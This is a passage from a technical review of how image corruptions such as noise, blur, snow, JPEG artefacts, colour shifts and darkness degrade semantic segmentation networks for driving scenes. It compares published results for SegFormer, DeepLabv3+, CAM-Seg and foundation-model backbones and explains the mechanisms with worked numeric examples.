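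The image data probably explain part of the difference. Nearly all corruptions do less harm on Virtual KITTI, which could mean that a rendered highway is easier to segment under bad conditions than a German city street. But an easier scene should also reduce the harm from fog, which is the same on both datasets. The gap is largest for snow, at 68 percentage points, followed by JPEG compression at 39.

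That leaves the snow function and its intensity as the most likely causes. Kamann and Rother used the five fixed levels of ImageNet-C, while Lambertenghi and colleagues set their own by eye. Even their most harmful snow level left SegFormer-B0 with 85% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 29% over all the Cityscapes-C levels. Either their snow function changes the image in a less harmful way, or its strongest setting is mild. The published scores don't show which is true, but running the same snow function on both datasets would.

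The same caution applies to noise, although there the two studies agree on the direction. SegFormer-B0 retains about twice as much accuracy under Gaussian noise on Virtual KITTI as on Cityscapes-C, even though only the Virtual KITTI average includes the two strongest noise levels.

### Model size and training

The six sizes of SegFormer share one design, so comparing them shows the effect of model size more clearly than comparing unrelated networks. In the new test, going from B0 to B5 raises retained accuracy from 33% to 73% under Gaussian noise and from 29% to 52% under snow, but only from 77% to 84% under defocus blur. Noise and snow harm the smallest model about equally, while snow is clearly worse for the largest. A ranking measured on a large model is therefore a poor guide for the small models that fit into a car's computer.

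Training can change the order too. The main subject of *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* is a training method that leaves the images clean and disturbs the model's internal features instead. A feature map X holds a vector of numbers for each position in the image. The method averages these vectors over all positions to get a single vector m, scales it to a fixed length ε, and adds the result to every position:

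X_new = X + ε · m / ‖m‖

During training, the disturbance is applied with a probability of 30%. It is meant to affect features everywhere in the image because a corruption such as noise does.

For SegFormer-B1, this raised the score under impulse noise from 23.7 to 51.4 and under snow from 28.3 to 49.3. The score under brightness changes stayed about the same (76.4 before, 76.1 after). For SegFormer-B5, the score rose under snow from 43.1 to 58.2 but fell under JPEG compression from 58.9 to 54.7. Frost then became the most harmful corruption for B5, with a score of 53.6, even though the network and the test images had not changed.

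The same experiments include a second list of corruptions, chosen to differ from those in Cityscapes-C. With ordinary training, SegFormer-B5 retained 71% on the second list and 81% on Cityscapes-C, while SegFormer-B0 retained 57% and 64%. A good average on Cityscapes-C thus overstates how well a model copes with other distortions.

### Newer architectures

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the largest recent comparison, covers 76 trained segmentation models and applies the 15 standard corruptions at level 3. Agnihotri and colleagues used the same software for their study. Both include newer designs such as InternImage and Mask2Former. Mask2Former predicts a set of masks, each with its own class probabilities, instead of classifying pixels one by one.

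Both studies publish their results for single corruptions as scatter plots, so they add little to a numerical ranking. On Cityscapes, larger models do somewhat better under most corruptions, though DeepLabv3+ with a small ResNet-18 backbone is an exception. The correlation is weak, much weaker than one would expect from the gains within the SegFormer family.

The benchmark's main finding about architecture is that transformer backbones handle corruptions significantly better than convolutional ones. This finding is based on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, rather than on driving images. The grouping is also questionable, because *SemSegBench & DetecBench* counts InternImage as a transformer even though it is built on deformable convolutions, which can shift the positions they sample. InternImage was among the most robust models in the benchmark, so a convolutional design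 accounts for part of the "transformer" result. Even InternImage lost significant accuracy under its worst corruption.

*HGFormer* (2023) introduced a model that groups pixels into parts before it forms whole objects. This model did significantly better than Mask2Former on Cityscapes-C at level 5.

More recent models build on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares two such models, both trained on Cityscapes, on Cityscapes-C at level 5. They score 20.2 and 18.8 under noise, 46.0 and 48.9 under weather corruptions, and 52.6 and 53.6 under digital corruptions.

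So training on a vast number of images did not make strong noise harmless. The scores here are also much lower under noise than under weather, whereas SegFormer-B5 does worse on snow and frost than on noise. This is partly because level 5 includes the strong noise that the usual Cityscapes-C averages leave out. Averaging within groups may also contribute, because a mild result for fog can hide a bad one for snow.

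### A model that noise hardly affects

One recent result contradicts the pattern. Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues (2025) report in *CAM-Seg* that their model lost less than 2% of its score under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, noise that strong turns about a fifth of mid-grey pixels fully black or white. The model also stayed fairly stable when black or white dots replaced half of the pixels. Removing all colour significantly reduced the model's accuracy, but had no effect on SegFormer's average score on Virtual KITTI.

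CAM-Seg treats segmentation as image generation. An encoder compresses the photograph into a grid of short vectors. A transformer and a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, then produce a matching grid for the label map. A decoder turns this grid into a picture in which each colour stands for a class.

CAM-Seg's diffusion model learns by removing noise, but that noise is added to the vectors of the label map and never to the photograph, so this training does not obviously explain the result. The encoder comes from an existing image generator, and Ahmed and colleagues kept it fixed. They describe no training on noisy photographs.

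The compression is a more plausible explanation. The encoder reduces each block of 16 × 16 pixels, or 768 colour values, to 16 numbers, which could average out noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. Shrinking the image may have the same effect, though the researchers tested neither explanation. CAM-Seg works on images of 768 × 768 pixels, while Cityscapes images are 2048 × 1024, so if the researchers added the noise before shrinking the images, the shrinking removed some of it.

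The score is another reason for caution. Ahmed and colleagues report average precision, which appears to be the mean over classes of the share of a class's predicted pixels that are correct. A missed pedestrian pixel doesn't lower the precision for pedestrians and counts only as a wrong pixel in another class, often a much larger one such as road. In the earlier example of 70 correct pedestrian pixels, 20 false ones and 30 missed ones, precision is 78%, while IoU is 58%. A model that misses more small objects under noise could therefore keep most of its average precision. The paper also tests no other model under the same noise, so it doesn't show that CAM-Seg is more robust than SegFormer.

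### Foundation models as backbones

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data for use in many tasks. Examples include CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Developers can use either as the backbone of a segmentation model.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies nine corruptions to the inputs of six CLIP and DINOv2 models and measures how far the vector that a model computes for an image moves when the image changes. One measure is the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors for all the distorted versions of an image. A radius of zero means that the corruption has no effect on the vector.

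All six models were sensitive to common corruptions. Frosted-glass blur lowered the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Under every corruption, CLIP's transformer versions were more stable than its convolutional versions of similar size. Liu and colleagues tested image classification and depth estimation but not segmentation, which needs a separate label for every pixel and may depend more on fine detail.

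Meta's newer model, DINOv3, is usually tested on ordinary images. The *DINOv3* paper (2025) measures segmentation on Cityscapes and two other datasets by training a linear classifier on the fixed backbone. This is a good test of what the features contain, but it doesn't rank corruptions.

A foundation model does not guarantee better segmentation, even on clean images. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested Mask2Former with three backbones, keeping the rest of the network the same. On Cityscapes, the version with DINOv2 scored lower than the one with ResNet-50, a much older convolutional network. Smith and Ferrie suspect that Cityscapes is not diverse enough to train the larger backbone well. They also note that foundation models were much more effective than other architectures in BRAVO, a competition for reliable segmentation. The advantage of such a backbone seems to depend on the training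 data and the test, so results for CLIP or DINOv2 in one setting cannot safely replace testing a particular driving model on corrupted versions of the images it will process.

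## Why do noise and damaged texture do so much harm, and blur often less?

A segmentation network builds its labels from small local patterns such as edges and surface texture. Blur removes some of these patterns. Noise covers them and also adds false ones all over the image, which seems to be the main reason it usually does more harm.

### What noise does inside a network

Take a kerb that is 15 grey levels brighter than the road, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20, independently for each pixel. For two neighbouring pixels on either side of the edge, the difference in brightness still averages 15, but it now has a standard deviation of

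√(20² + 20²) = 28.3

In about 30% of these pairs, the road pixel is brighter than the kerb pixel. The noise also creates false edges. On an evenly grey road, about 60% of neighbouring pixel pairs now differ by 15 levels or more.

The first layers of a convolutional network consist of small filters that respond to edges, spots and fine patterns. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, and on a smooth road most edge filters give sums near zero. Noise makes these sums fluctuate. Most networks then set negative sums to zero, so the negative fluctuations no longer cancel the positive ones. If noise gives a filter's sums a standard deviation of s, its average output across the road rises from near zero to about 0.4s.

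Later layers expect outputs in the range that was normal during training. Many networks even rescale each filter's output with a mean and standard deviation stored at that time, a step called batch normalisation:

rescaled output = (output − stored mean) / stored standard deviation

Noise changes the actual mean and spread but not the stored ones, so the later layers receive unfamiliar values even where the noise hid nothing important.

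Averaging over a square of n by n pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 20 to 20/n, because independent errors partly cancel. The share of comparisons across the kerb that are reversed falls from 30% to 6% with 3 by 3 pixels, and to 0.4% with 5 by 5.

Averaging also lowers resolution, so the position of the kerb becomes uncertain by a few pixels and small objects merge with their surroundings. A pole 3 pixels wide and 15 levels brighter than its background keeps only 9 levels of contrast in a 5 by 5 average. Contrast and noise are both 40% lower than in a 3 by 3 average, so the larger square gains nothing. A distant traffic light of 3 by 3 pixels with the same initial contrast keeps only 5.4 levels, which makes it harder to detect than with the 3 by 3 average. A network could learn better filters, such as ones that average along the pole, but training on clean images does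 little to favour them.

### How strong the test noise is

The kerb example corresponds to the mildest noise in the standard test. The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. For images larger than 64 pixels, it sets the standard deviation of Gaussian noise at severity levels 1 to 5 to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 of the brightness range, or 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97 grey levels. At severity 5, an average must cover roughly 14 by 14 pixels to make the kerb as clear as a 3 by 3 average does at severity 1.

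Averaging cannot undo all of the damage at level 5 because the code cuts off values below black, so in dark areas the upward errors outweigh the downward ones. A dark grey of 30 rises to about 55 on average, so shadows and asphalt look brighter as well as grainier.

Shot noise and speckle noise are weaker in dark areas than Gaussian noise at the same level. For a dark pixel with a value of 40 at level 3, the code gives a standard deviation of 46 for Gaussian noise, 29 for shot noise and 14 for speckle noise. In real cameras, noise is stronger in dark areas. Kamann and Rother imitate this in their camera noise model, which combines a random brightness error shared by all three colour channels with a separate random error for each channel.

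Xception-71 did much better under this camera noise than under Gaussian noise, but the camera noise was also weaker. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio of the distorted Cityscapes images (apparently in decibels) and the model's score, both averaged over levels 1 to 3. A higher ratio means weaker noise.

| Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | mIoU, Xception-71 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 8.6 | 10.8 |
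| Gaussian | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| Shot | 10.7 | 19.4 |
| Speckle | 13.8 | 41.2 |
| Camera noise model | 17.8 | 50.2 |

The two columns have the same order, so the strength of the noise alone could explain how the noise types rank. The results are therefore not evidence that networks cope better with noise because it is realistic.

### Reliance on texture

Noise may do so much harm because networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, which noise damages more easily than shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer was one of the two objects, people chose the one that matched the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, chose the one that matched the texture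 78% of the time.

The researchers then repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose shape 81% of the time. Training on original and repainted images together reduced the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, although the network had seen none of them in training. On a scale where AlexNet's error is 100, the error fell from 79.8 to 66.2 under Gaussian noise and from 74.7 to 69.6 under defocus blur. The larger drop under noise fits the texture explanation.

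Training on the repainted images alone still helped against noise, but the error rose to 88.8 under defocus blur and from 76.8 to 89.3 under JPEG compression. Part of the increase must come from the network's lower accuracy on clean images, which was 60% instead of 76%. Geirhos and colleagues also suspect that the paintings contained so much fine detail that the network learned to rely on sharp edges. If so, a network can rely more on shape than on texture and still depend on detail that blur removes.

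In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original experiment. They point out that the supposed texture of the mixed images also contained contours and parts of objects and covered the background. They weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a smoothing filter suppressed texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts.

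The 80% is weaker evidence than it looks. In a check on 800 images, almost the same filter left about half of the fine detail, so the network still had some texture to use. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Their results for other networks are more convincing. With a modern training recipe, the same ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images, close to the 64% for a standard vision transformer. How much a convolutional network relies on local patterns therefore depends heavily on its training.

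The texture explanation remains common, and *ODF-Net* (2026), a paper on recognising objects in degraded images, still starts from it. The dispute matters less for noise than it might seem. Random pixel errors hide the outline of a wheel or a kerb as well as the grain of asphalt, so a network that relies on either will perform worse.

### Sensitivity by spatial frequency

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) sorts corruptions by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image. Broad areas of sky and road have low frequencies, and fine detail has high ones. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, but independent pixel noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it can easily drown out fine detail.

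To find out which frequencies matter to a network, they added one wave pattern at a time to an image x:

x_new = x + r · v · U

Here U is a wave pattern of a single frequency and direction, v is its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. They kept v fixed and recorded the error for each pattern. Classifiers with ordinary training were highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Tsuzuku and Sato reported the same result in 2019, according to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023).

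This explains why noise is so harmful, and also why simply smoothing the image is a poor remedy. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with a filter in front of it that passes only low frequencies. On images of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the filter keeps a square of 45 by 45 frequencies:

45² / 224² = 4%

It therefore removes about 96% of the energy of independent noise. Yet accuracy under Gaussian noise rose only from 45% to 49%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 71%. The remaining noise was at frequencies the network was still sensitive to. Another classifier, whose training included noisy images, reached 70% under the same noise. The noisy images therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the ordinary network failed to use it. This may not be true for segmentation, where a distant pedestrian can cover only a few pixels.

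The harm some corruptions do evidently depends on how their waves line up to form patches and gradients, as well as on how strong each frequency is. Yin and colleagues created noise with the same average strength at each frequency as artificial fog, then trained a network on small images with this noise added. If only frequency mattered, the training should have helped against fog, but accuracy under the strongest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

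### Evidence from segmentation networks

All the texture and frequency experiments above used classifiers. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested 23 segmentation models on Cityscapes and on ADE20K. They removed texture with edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, leaving smooth surfaces and clear outlines.

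The main comparison includes four convolutional networks and three transformers. On the texture-free Cityscapes images, the convolutional networks kept 20–27% of their clean score and the transformers kept about half. The gap under noise was similar, with 33–37% for the convolutional networks and 61–67% for the transformers. Mask2Former, which appears in both groups, kept 33% under noise with a convolutional backbone (ResNet-101) and 67% with a transformer backbone (Swin).

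Across all 23 models on Cityscapes, the score on texture-free images had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the accuracy retained under noise, compared with 0.29 for the score on clean images. This supports the texture explanation, but the score on texture-free images predicted robustness to blur even better, with a correlation of 0.90. Removing texture is a form of smoothing, so the test may partly measure how well a model handles missing detail.

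In these results, blur did less harm than noise to all four convolutional networks but more harm to two transformers. SegFormer kept 61% under noise and 55% under blur, and Mask2Former with Swin kept 67% and 63%. For transformers, which corruption does more harm can depend on how strong the chosen blur and noise are.

### JPEG, snow and frost

Kamann and Rother apply the texture explanation to their results. They observe that noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression, which corrupt texture, often do more harm than blur, brightness, contrast and geometric distortion, which preserve it to some extent. Blur fits poorly in the second group, because strong blur erases texture almost completely. A distinction between corruptions that add false detail and those that remove detail fits the ranking better.

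JPEG compression both removes real texture and adds false edges. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the patterns' amplitudes, most coarsely for fine detail. This erases faint grain and creates visible steps between blocks. The yamle code uses quality settings from 25 down to 7 on a scale that normally runs to 100. At a setting of 7, the standard rounding table stores a block's average brightness in steps of about 14 grey levels, so a smooth road can contain false edges almost as strong as the kerb in the example. Smoothing does not remove these errors, because all the pixels in a block share them. In the test by Yin and colleagues, the low-frequency filter lowered accuracy under JPEG compression from 66% to 57%.

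For snow, the code generates random spots, stretches them into streaks, and adds them to the image twice, the second time upside down. It also mixes in a brighter, greyer version of the image. At level 5, this step alone turns grey pixels white if their value is above about 161, even where there are no flakes. Snow is therefore partly a texture corruption and partly an extreme change in brightness and colour.

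The frost corruption is a weighted sum of the image and a photograph of ice. At severity 5, the image has a weight of 0.6 and the ice 0.75. This reduces the kerb's contrast from 15 grey levels to 9, and the ice crystals add real edges to the image.

Snow streaks and frost crystals extend over many pixels, so local averaging hardly weakens them, unlike pixel noise. This may be why snow and frost remain so harmful to SegFormer-B5, which copes with noise much better than older networks. Reducing a network's reliance on texture also seems to help less against snow and frost than against noise. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, training on original and repainted images lowered the error by about 14 points under Gaussian noise, 10 under snow and 4 under frost.

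### Blur removes small objects first

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The 15-level step in brightness at the kerb becomes a gradual slope, but the road and the pavement on either side keep their brightness, so a network can still label both correctly except near the boundary.

Blur harms small objects more than large ones. At level 5, defocus blur averages over a disc with a radius of 10 pixels. A nearby pedestrian 80 pixels wide keeps full contrast in the middle, while a distant one 8 pixels wide keeps only about half. Kamann and Rother saw this pattern in their networks' predictions, where errors increased especially for distant objects. The networks overlooked people or confused them with similar classes such as riders. But blur can also affect large regions. In one example of artificial blur, Xception-71 labelled large areas of road as pavement.

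Since IoU gives distant objects little weight, blur may be more dangerous than its mIoU suggests.

Blur reduces accuracy more when a network relies on fine detail. The ImageNet classifier with the low-frequency filter, which never had access to fine detail, was 58% accurate under defocus blur, compared with 50% for the ordinary network.

The standard artificial blurs are also much stronger than the blur of an ordinary lens. A real lens spreads each point of light into a small spot, and a point-spread function describes the shape of that spot. Kamann and Rother calculated such functions with Zemax, an optical design program. Most of the light stays near the centre of the spot, so edges remain fairly sharp.

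Most of the twelve networks lost about 2 points of mIoU to this realistic blur, but two older designs, FCN8s-VGG16 and DilatedNet, lost 5.3 and 7.5 points. For comparison, Xception-71 lost 14.5 points to motion blur, 17.7 to defocus blur and 26.6 to frosted glass, which also shuffles nearby pixels.

The result is reassuring about normal lens imperfections, but it doesn't cover a camera that is out of focus or moving quickly. In those cases, the stronger artificial blurs may be closer to reality.

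### Changing the network

If noise harms predictions through local patterns, networks that combine information over larger areas should resist it better. Kamann and Rother tested several design choices by changing one part of DeepLabv3+ at a time and retraining the network on clean images. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes with the Xception-71 backbone.

| Version | Clean | Gaussian noise | Camera noise | Defocus blur | Snow |
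|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.6 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 18.8 |
| Without atrous convolutions | 77.9 | 7.7 | 43.2 | 57.9 | 18.2 |
| With Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 59.4 | 14.4 |
| With global average pooling | 78.6 | 9.7 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 16.8 |
| Without long-range link | 77.9 | 13.9 | 49.9 | 63.2 | 16.9 |
| Without multi-scale module | 73.9 | 18.5 | 44.7 | 59.5 | 17.6 |

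An atrous convolution leaves gaps between the pixels that a filter combines, so the same number of weights covers a larger area. Replacing these convolutions in the backbone with ordinary ones lowered the score by less than one point on clean images but halved it under Gaussian noise. At the mildest noise level, the loss was 12.2 points for Xception-71, 10.8 for ResNet-101 and 8.0 for ResNet-50. Kamann and Rother suggest that the effect is smaller under blur because neighbouring pixels in a blurred image are nearly the same, so a filter that skips some of them gathers more information.

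An automatic search designed the Dense Prediction Cell, a replacement for the standard multi-scale module, to maximize accuracy on clean images. It has the best clean score in the table but the worst score under Gaussian noise. Kamann and Rother conclude that the search fitted the design too closely to clean data.

In the other versions, a wider view did not always help. Global average pooling, which adds information from the whole image, lowered the scores under noise. Removing the multi-scale module, which also uses widely spaced filters, raised the score under Gaussian noise but lowered it under camera noise. Removing the long-range link slightly lowered the scores under noise, even though the link passes early features, which noise affects directly, to the last part of the network.

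The scores under noise have a standard deviation of 0.2 points or less, so chance variation in the test noise is unlikely to explain the large differences. But the study appears to have trained each version only once, so some of the variation could come from training. The effects were also weaker on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, where removing atrous convolutions made little difference under noise for most backbones and no longer hurt under blur. Kamann and Rother attribute the blur result to the many small, distant objects in Cityscapes, which PASCAL VOC largely lacks.

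## Why do global colour and brightness changes often barely matter, and when do they?

A global colour or brightness change alters every pixel by the same rule, so a car's outline stays in place and the road keeps its texture. In principle, this makes the change easy to tolerate. Most networks have no built-in tolerance and probably learn it from training images with randomly altered brightness and colour. Global changes do matter when they erase the differences between pixels or give objects misleading colours.

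### What brightness and contrast changes preserve

Most changes of brightness and contrast have the form

y = a · x + b

Here x is the old pixel value, the gain a stretches or compresses the differences between pixels, and the offset b makes every pixel lighter or darker. If a is positive and no value leaves the range from 0 to 255, a pixel that was brighter than its neighbour stays brighter.

The table shows four grey surfaces before and after a change that halves the contrast and adds 60.

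| | Shadow | Road | Kerb | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 80 | 100 | 115 | 145 |
| After y = 0.5x + 60 | 100 | 110 | 117.5 | 132.5 |
| Normalised, in both cases | −1.26 | −0.42 | 0.21 | 1.48 |

To normalise the values, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation:

normalised value = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose an adjustment changes every pixel value x to a · x + b, with a positive. The image's mean becomes a · mean + b and its standard deviation is multiplied by a, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a and b. A network that normalised each image this way would give the same output with or without the adjustment.

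Most networks use fixed constants instead. The example settings in *Tutorial 1* of MMSegmentation, a widely used library of segmentation code, subtract 123.7 from every red value and divide the result by 58.4, whatever the image. These constants don't remove the adjustment before it reaches the network, so the road in the table moves from −0.41 to −0.23, and the step from road to kerb shrinks from 0.26 to 0.13.

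Edge filters remove part of the effect of a global brightness or contrast change. If neighbouring pixels at a kerb differ by 15 levels, a filter that subtracts one from the other outputs 15, and it still outputs 15 if every pixel becomes 30 levels brighter. Halving the contrast halves the output to 7.5, but on a smooth road the output stays at zero, so no false edges appear. Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which recalculates the mean and spread of the features at each position from the current image. This can partly cancel a change in gain, though it is unclear how much it helps SegFormer.

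### Adjustments that erase or reverse differences

Brightening an image can destroy detail when it pushes pixel values past the maximum of 255. If the road has a value of 100 and the kerb 115, adding 150 to every pixel raises the road to 250 but the kerb only to 255, so the difference between them shrinks from 15 levels to 5. Adding 160 turns both white, and no later normalisation can recover the kerb. An overexposed camera image loses detail in the same way.

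Very low contrast has a similar effect because stored images contain only whole grey levels. If a program reduces all differences from mid-grey (128) to 5% of their size, the road moves to 126.6 and the kerb to 127.35, and both round to 127.

A strong increase in saturation, by contrast, can turn tiny colour differences into large ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues change saturation in a colour representation that separates it from hue and brightness. In that representation, asphalt with red, green and blue values of 100, 102 and 105 has a saturation of about 5%. Multiplying the saturation by 20 changes the values to 5, 45 and 105, so the grey road turns deep blue. Slight tints in neighbouring patches of asphalt can become different vivid colours, which may be one reason why saturation harmed most of the older networks on Cityscapes-C.

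Inverting an image replaces each pixel value x with 255 − x, which is a gain of −1. A kerb that was lighter than the road becomes darker than it. All edges stay in place, but each one reverses direction, so a change from light to dark becomes a change from dark to light.

Swapping colour channels can also reverse the order of brightness. Suppose the sky has red, green and blue values of 120, 170 and 230, and the building in front of it has 170, 165 and 160. The usual formula for brightness is

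brightness = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue

The sky has a brightness of 162 and the building 166. Swapping red and blue turns the sky orange and changes its brightness to 182, while the building's changes to 164. For a network that has learned to associate blue with sky, the orange is evidence against the correct class. Conversion to greyscale removes the colour evidence, which is less harmful than making it wrong. This fits SegFormer's results for false colour and greyscale on Virtual KITTI.

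However, converting the image to greyscale nearly removes the edge between the sky and the building, because they differ by 70 levels in the blue channel but by only 4 in brightness.

White balance multiplies each colour channel by its own gain, so the order of values within a channel stays the same. Lambertenghi and colleagues used it to correct the colours, and a computer-rendered scene probably needs little correction. The unchanged score therefore doesn't show what happens when a camera's white balance is wrong and gives the whole street a strong orange or blue cast.

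### How much segmentation depends on colour

Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, measured how well networks learn semantic segmentation when some of the image information is missing. They made versions of Cityscapes without colour, without brightness or without texture, and trained two networks on each version. These were DeepLabv3 (the predecessor of DeepLabv3+) with a small ResNet-18 backbone, and SegFormer-B1. They trained all networks from random weights, which partly explains why the scores are lower than usual, and deliberately used no random colour changes in training.

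The table gives mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images. The networks trained on grey images were also tested on grey images. The networks trained on smoothed images, which have clear outlines but hardly any texture, were tested on images with normal texture.

| Training images | DeepLabv3 | SegFormer-B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Grey | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Hue and saturation, no brightness | 59.9 | 58.8 |
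| Smoothed, in colour | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Smoothed, grey | 27.9 | 39.0 |

On Cityscapes, removing colour lowered DeepLabv3's score by 1.0 point and SegFormer's by 1.9 points. These losses are small but probably real, since repeated training runs of the same network differed by about half a point. DeepLabv3 did as well in grey as in colour on two other datasets, one of scenes from the CARLA driving simulator and the other a varied collection of photographs called PASCAL Context. Removing brightness lowered the Cityscapes scores more, by 5.3 and 7.6 points.

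Colour contributes so little partly because it rarely identifies a class. Mütze and colleagues also trained a network to predict each pixel's class from that pixel's colour alone, and it reached 11.3%. A grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall, a building or a car, and it can only be identified from its surroundings.

Colour is much more useful when texture is missing. Among the networks trained on smoothed images, colour added 14.4 points for DeepLabv3 and 11.5 for SegFormer. The training and test images differed, so colour may have helped mainly because it was the same in both. Still, the result suggests that a colour change could hurt performance more on an already blurred image than on a sharp one, an effect that tests applying one corruption at a time would miss.

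Mütze and colleagues showed that a network can learn to do without colour, but they didn't test whether a network trained on colour images copes when the colours are missing or wrong. On Virtual KITTI, SegFormer coped with missing colours, while the noise-resistant CAM-Seg lost accuracy.

### Training with random colour changes

Photometric augmentation directly trains a network to ignore global colour and brightness changes. The training program changes an image's colours but keeps its label map. Suppose the network has learned that very bright pixels at the top of an image are sky. When the program darkens the image, this rule fails, and the training step weakens it. Rules that work at any brightness, such as those based on outlines, remain.

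SegFormer's training very likely included such colour changes, although Xie and colleagues don't mention them. They used the MMSegmentation library, whose example settings for Cityscapes include a step called PhotoMetricDistortion. A settings file for ADE20K, *ade20k_640x640.py*, also includes this step, and its crop size matches the one they used for SegFormer-B5 on that dataset. This is not proof, because the example settings are for PSPNet.

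PhotoMetricDistortion changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue independently, each with a probability of 50%, according to the *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2025), so only about one image in 16 keeps its original colours. SegFormer was trained on Cityscapes for 160,000 steps with eight image crops each, or about 430 crops from each of the 2,975 training images. If the training included PhotoMetricDistortion, about 400 of those 430 crops had altered colours.

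The older DeepLabv3+ networks had no such training. This fits the results for brightness changes on Cityscapes-C, where SegFormer-B5 retains 98% of its accuracy and the DeepLabv3+ versions retain 72% to 87%.

But the two models also differ in architecture, size and much of their training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of augmentation. Backbones clearly matter too, because networks with the same augmentation range from 72% to 87%. SETR, the other transformer in the comparison, retains 95% under brightness changes, but Xie and colleagues may have trained it with the same code. GSCNN, a convolutional network, retains 94% under brightness changes but only 77% under contrast changes. This difference is hard to interpret without knowing how its developers altered their training images.

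A clean test would train one network twice, with and without photometric augmentation, and run both versions on the same corrupted images. The closest experiments used only ordinary test images. In an entry for the GOOSE challenge, whose off-road images range from dark forest to bright snow, adding PhotoMetricDistortion to a network that already had geometric augmentation raised the validation mIoU by 0.48 points. *Colour augmentation for improved semi-supervised semantic segmentation* (2021) found a slight improvement on Cityscapes for networks trained on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images. Tolerating unusual colours has little benefit on ordinary images, so the gain on corrupted images could be much larger.

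Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, do aim at corrupted images. During training, their method measures which strengths of each distortion lower the network's score most, and then uses those strengths more often. To lighten a colour channel, they use

v_new = α · 255 + (1 − α) · v

Blending an image with white at weight α multiplies each pixel value by 1 − α and adds 255α. With α = 0.5, the road moves from 100 to 177.5 and the kerb from 115 to 185. The step between them shrinks from 15 levels to 7.5, but both values stay below the white limit of 255.

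On Cityscapes, PSPNet scored 35.7 with simple augmentation and 71.8 with the method, while SegFormer scored 48.4 and 76.3. These gains are hard to interpret because PSPNet normally scores above 78 on clean Cityscapes images, so either the baseline was poorly trained or the test was harder than usual. The method also combines colour changes with rotation, shearing, noise and blur, and any of these could have produced the improvement.

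Photometric augmentation is unlikely to help against noise. The GOOSE report suggests that the augmentation makes a network rely on shape and texture instead of colour, and noise damages both.

### Why darkness is worse than low brightness

Darkening a stored daytime image reduces the noise along with the contrast, so the result differs from a photograph taken in the dark. Suppose the brightness step at a kerb is 15 grey levels and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Dividing every pixel value by ten reduces the step to 1.5 levels and the noise to 0.3, so apart from rounding, the kerb is as clear as before.

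When a real scene gets darker, the light dims before the camera's electronics add their noise. With a tenth of the light, the brightness step between road and kerb is 1.5 levels, while the noise from the electronics is still about 3. The road now looks brighter than the kerb in 36% of neighbouring pixel pairs across the edge. Amplifying the image by ten restores the step to 15 levels but also raises the noise to about 30.

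Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, imitate this by darkening Cityscapes images and adding Gaussian noise. They mainly study models that answer questions about images, but they also report segmentation scores. For the darkening they use gamma correction:

y = 255 · (x / 255)^γ

When γ is above 1, this darkens the image but leaves black and white unchanged and preserves the order of all values. The table shows how it changes two pairs of pixels before the noise is added, and the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ on the finished images.

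| Level | γ | Road and kerb | Two surfaces in shadow | mIoU, DeepLabv3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 100 and 115 | 40 and 50 | 77 |
| 1 (dusk) | 1.6 | 57 and 71 | 13 and 19 | 73 |
| 2 (night with street lighting) | 2.2 | 33 and 44 | 4 and 7 | 48 |
| 3 (extremely dark) | 3.0 | 15 and 23 | 1 and 2 | 26 |

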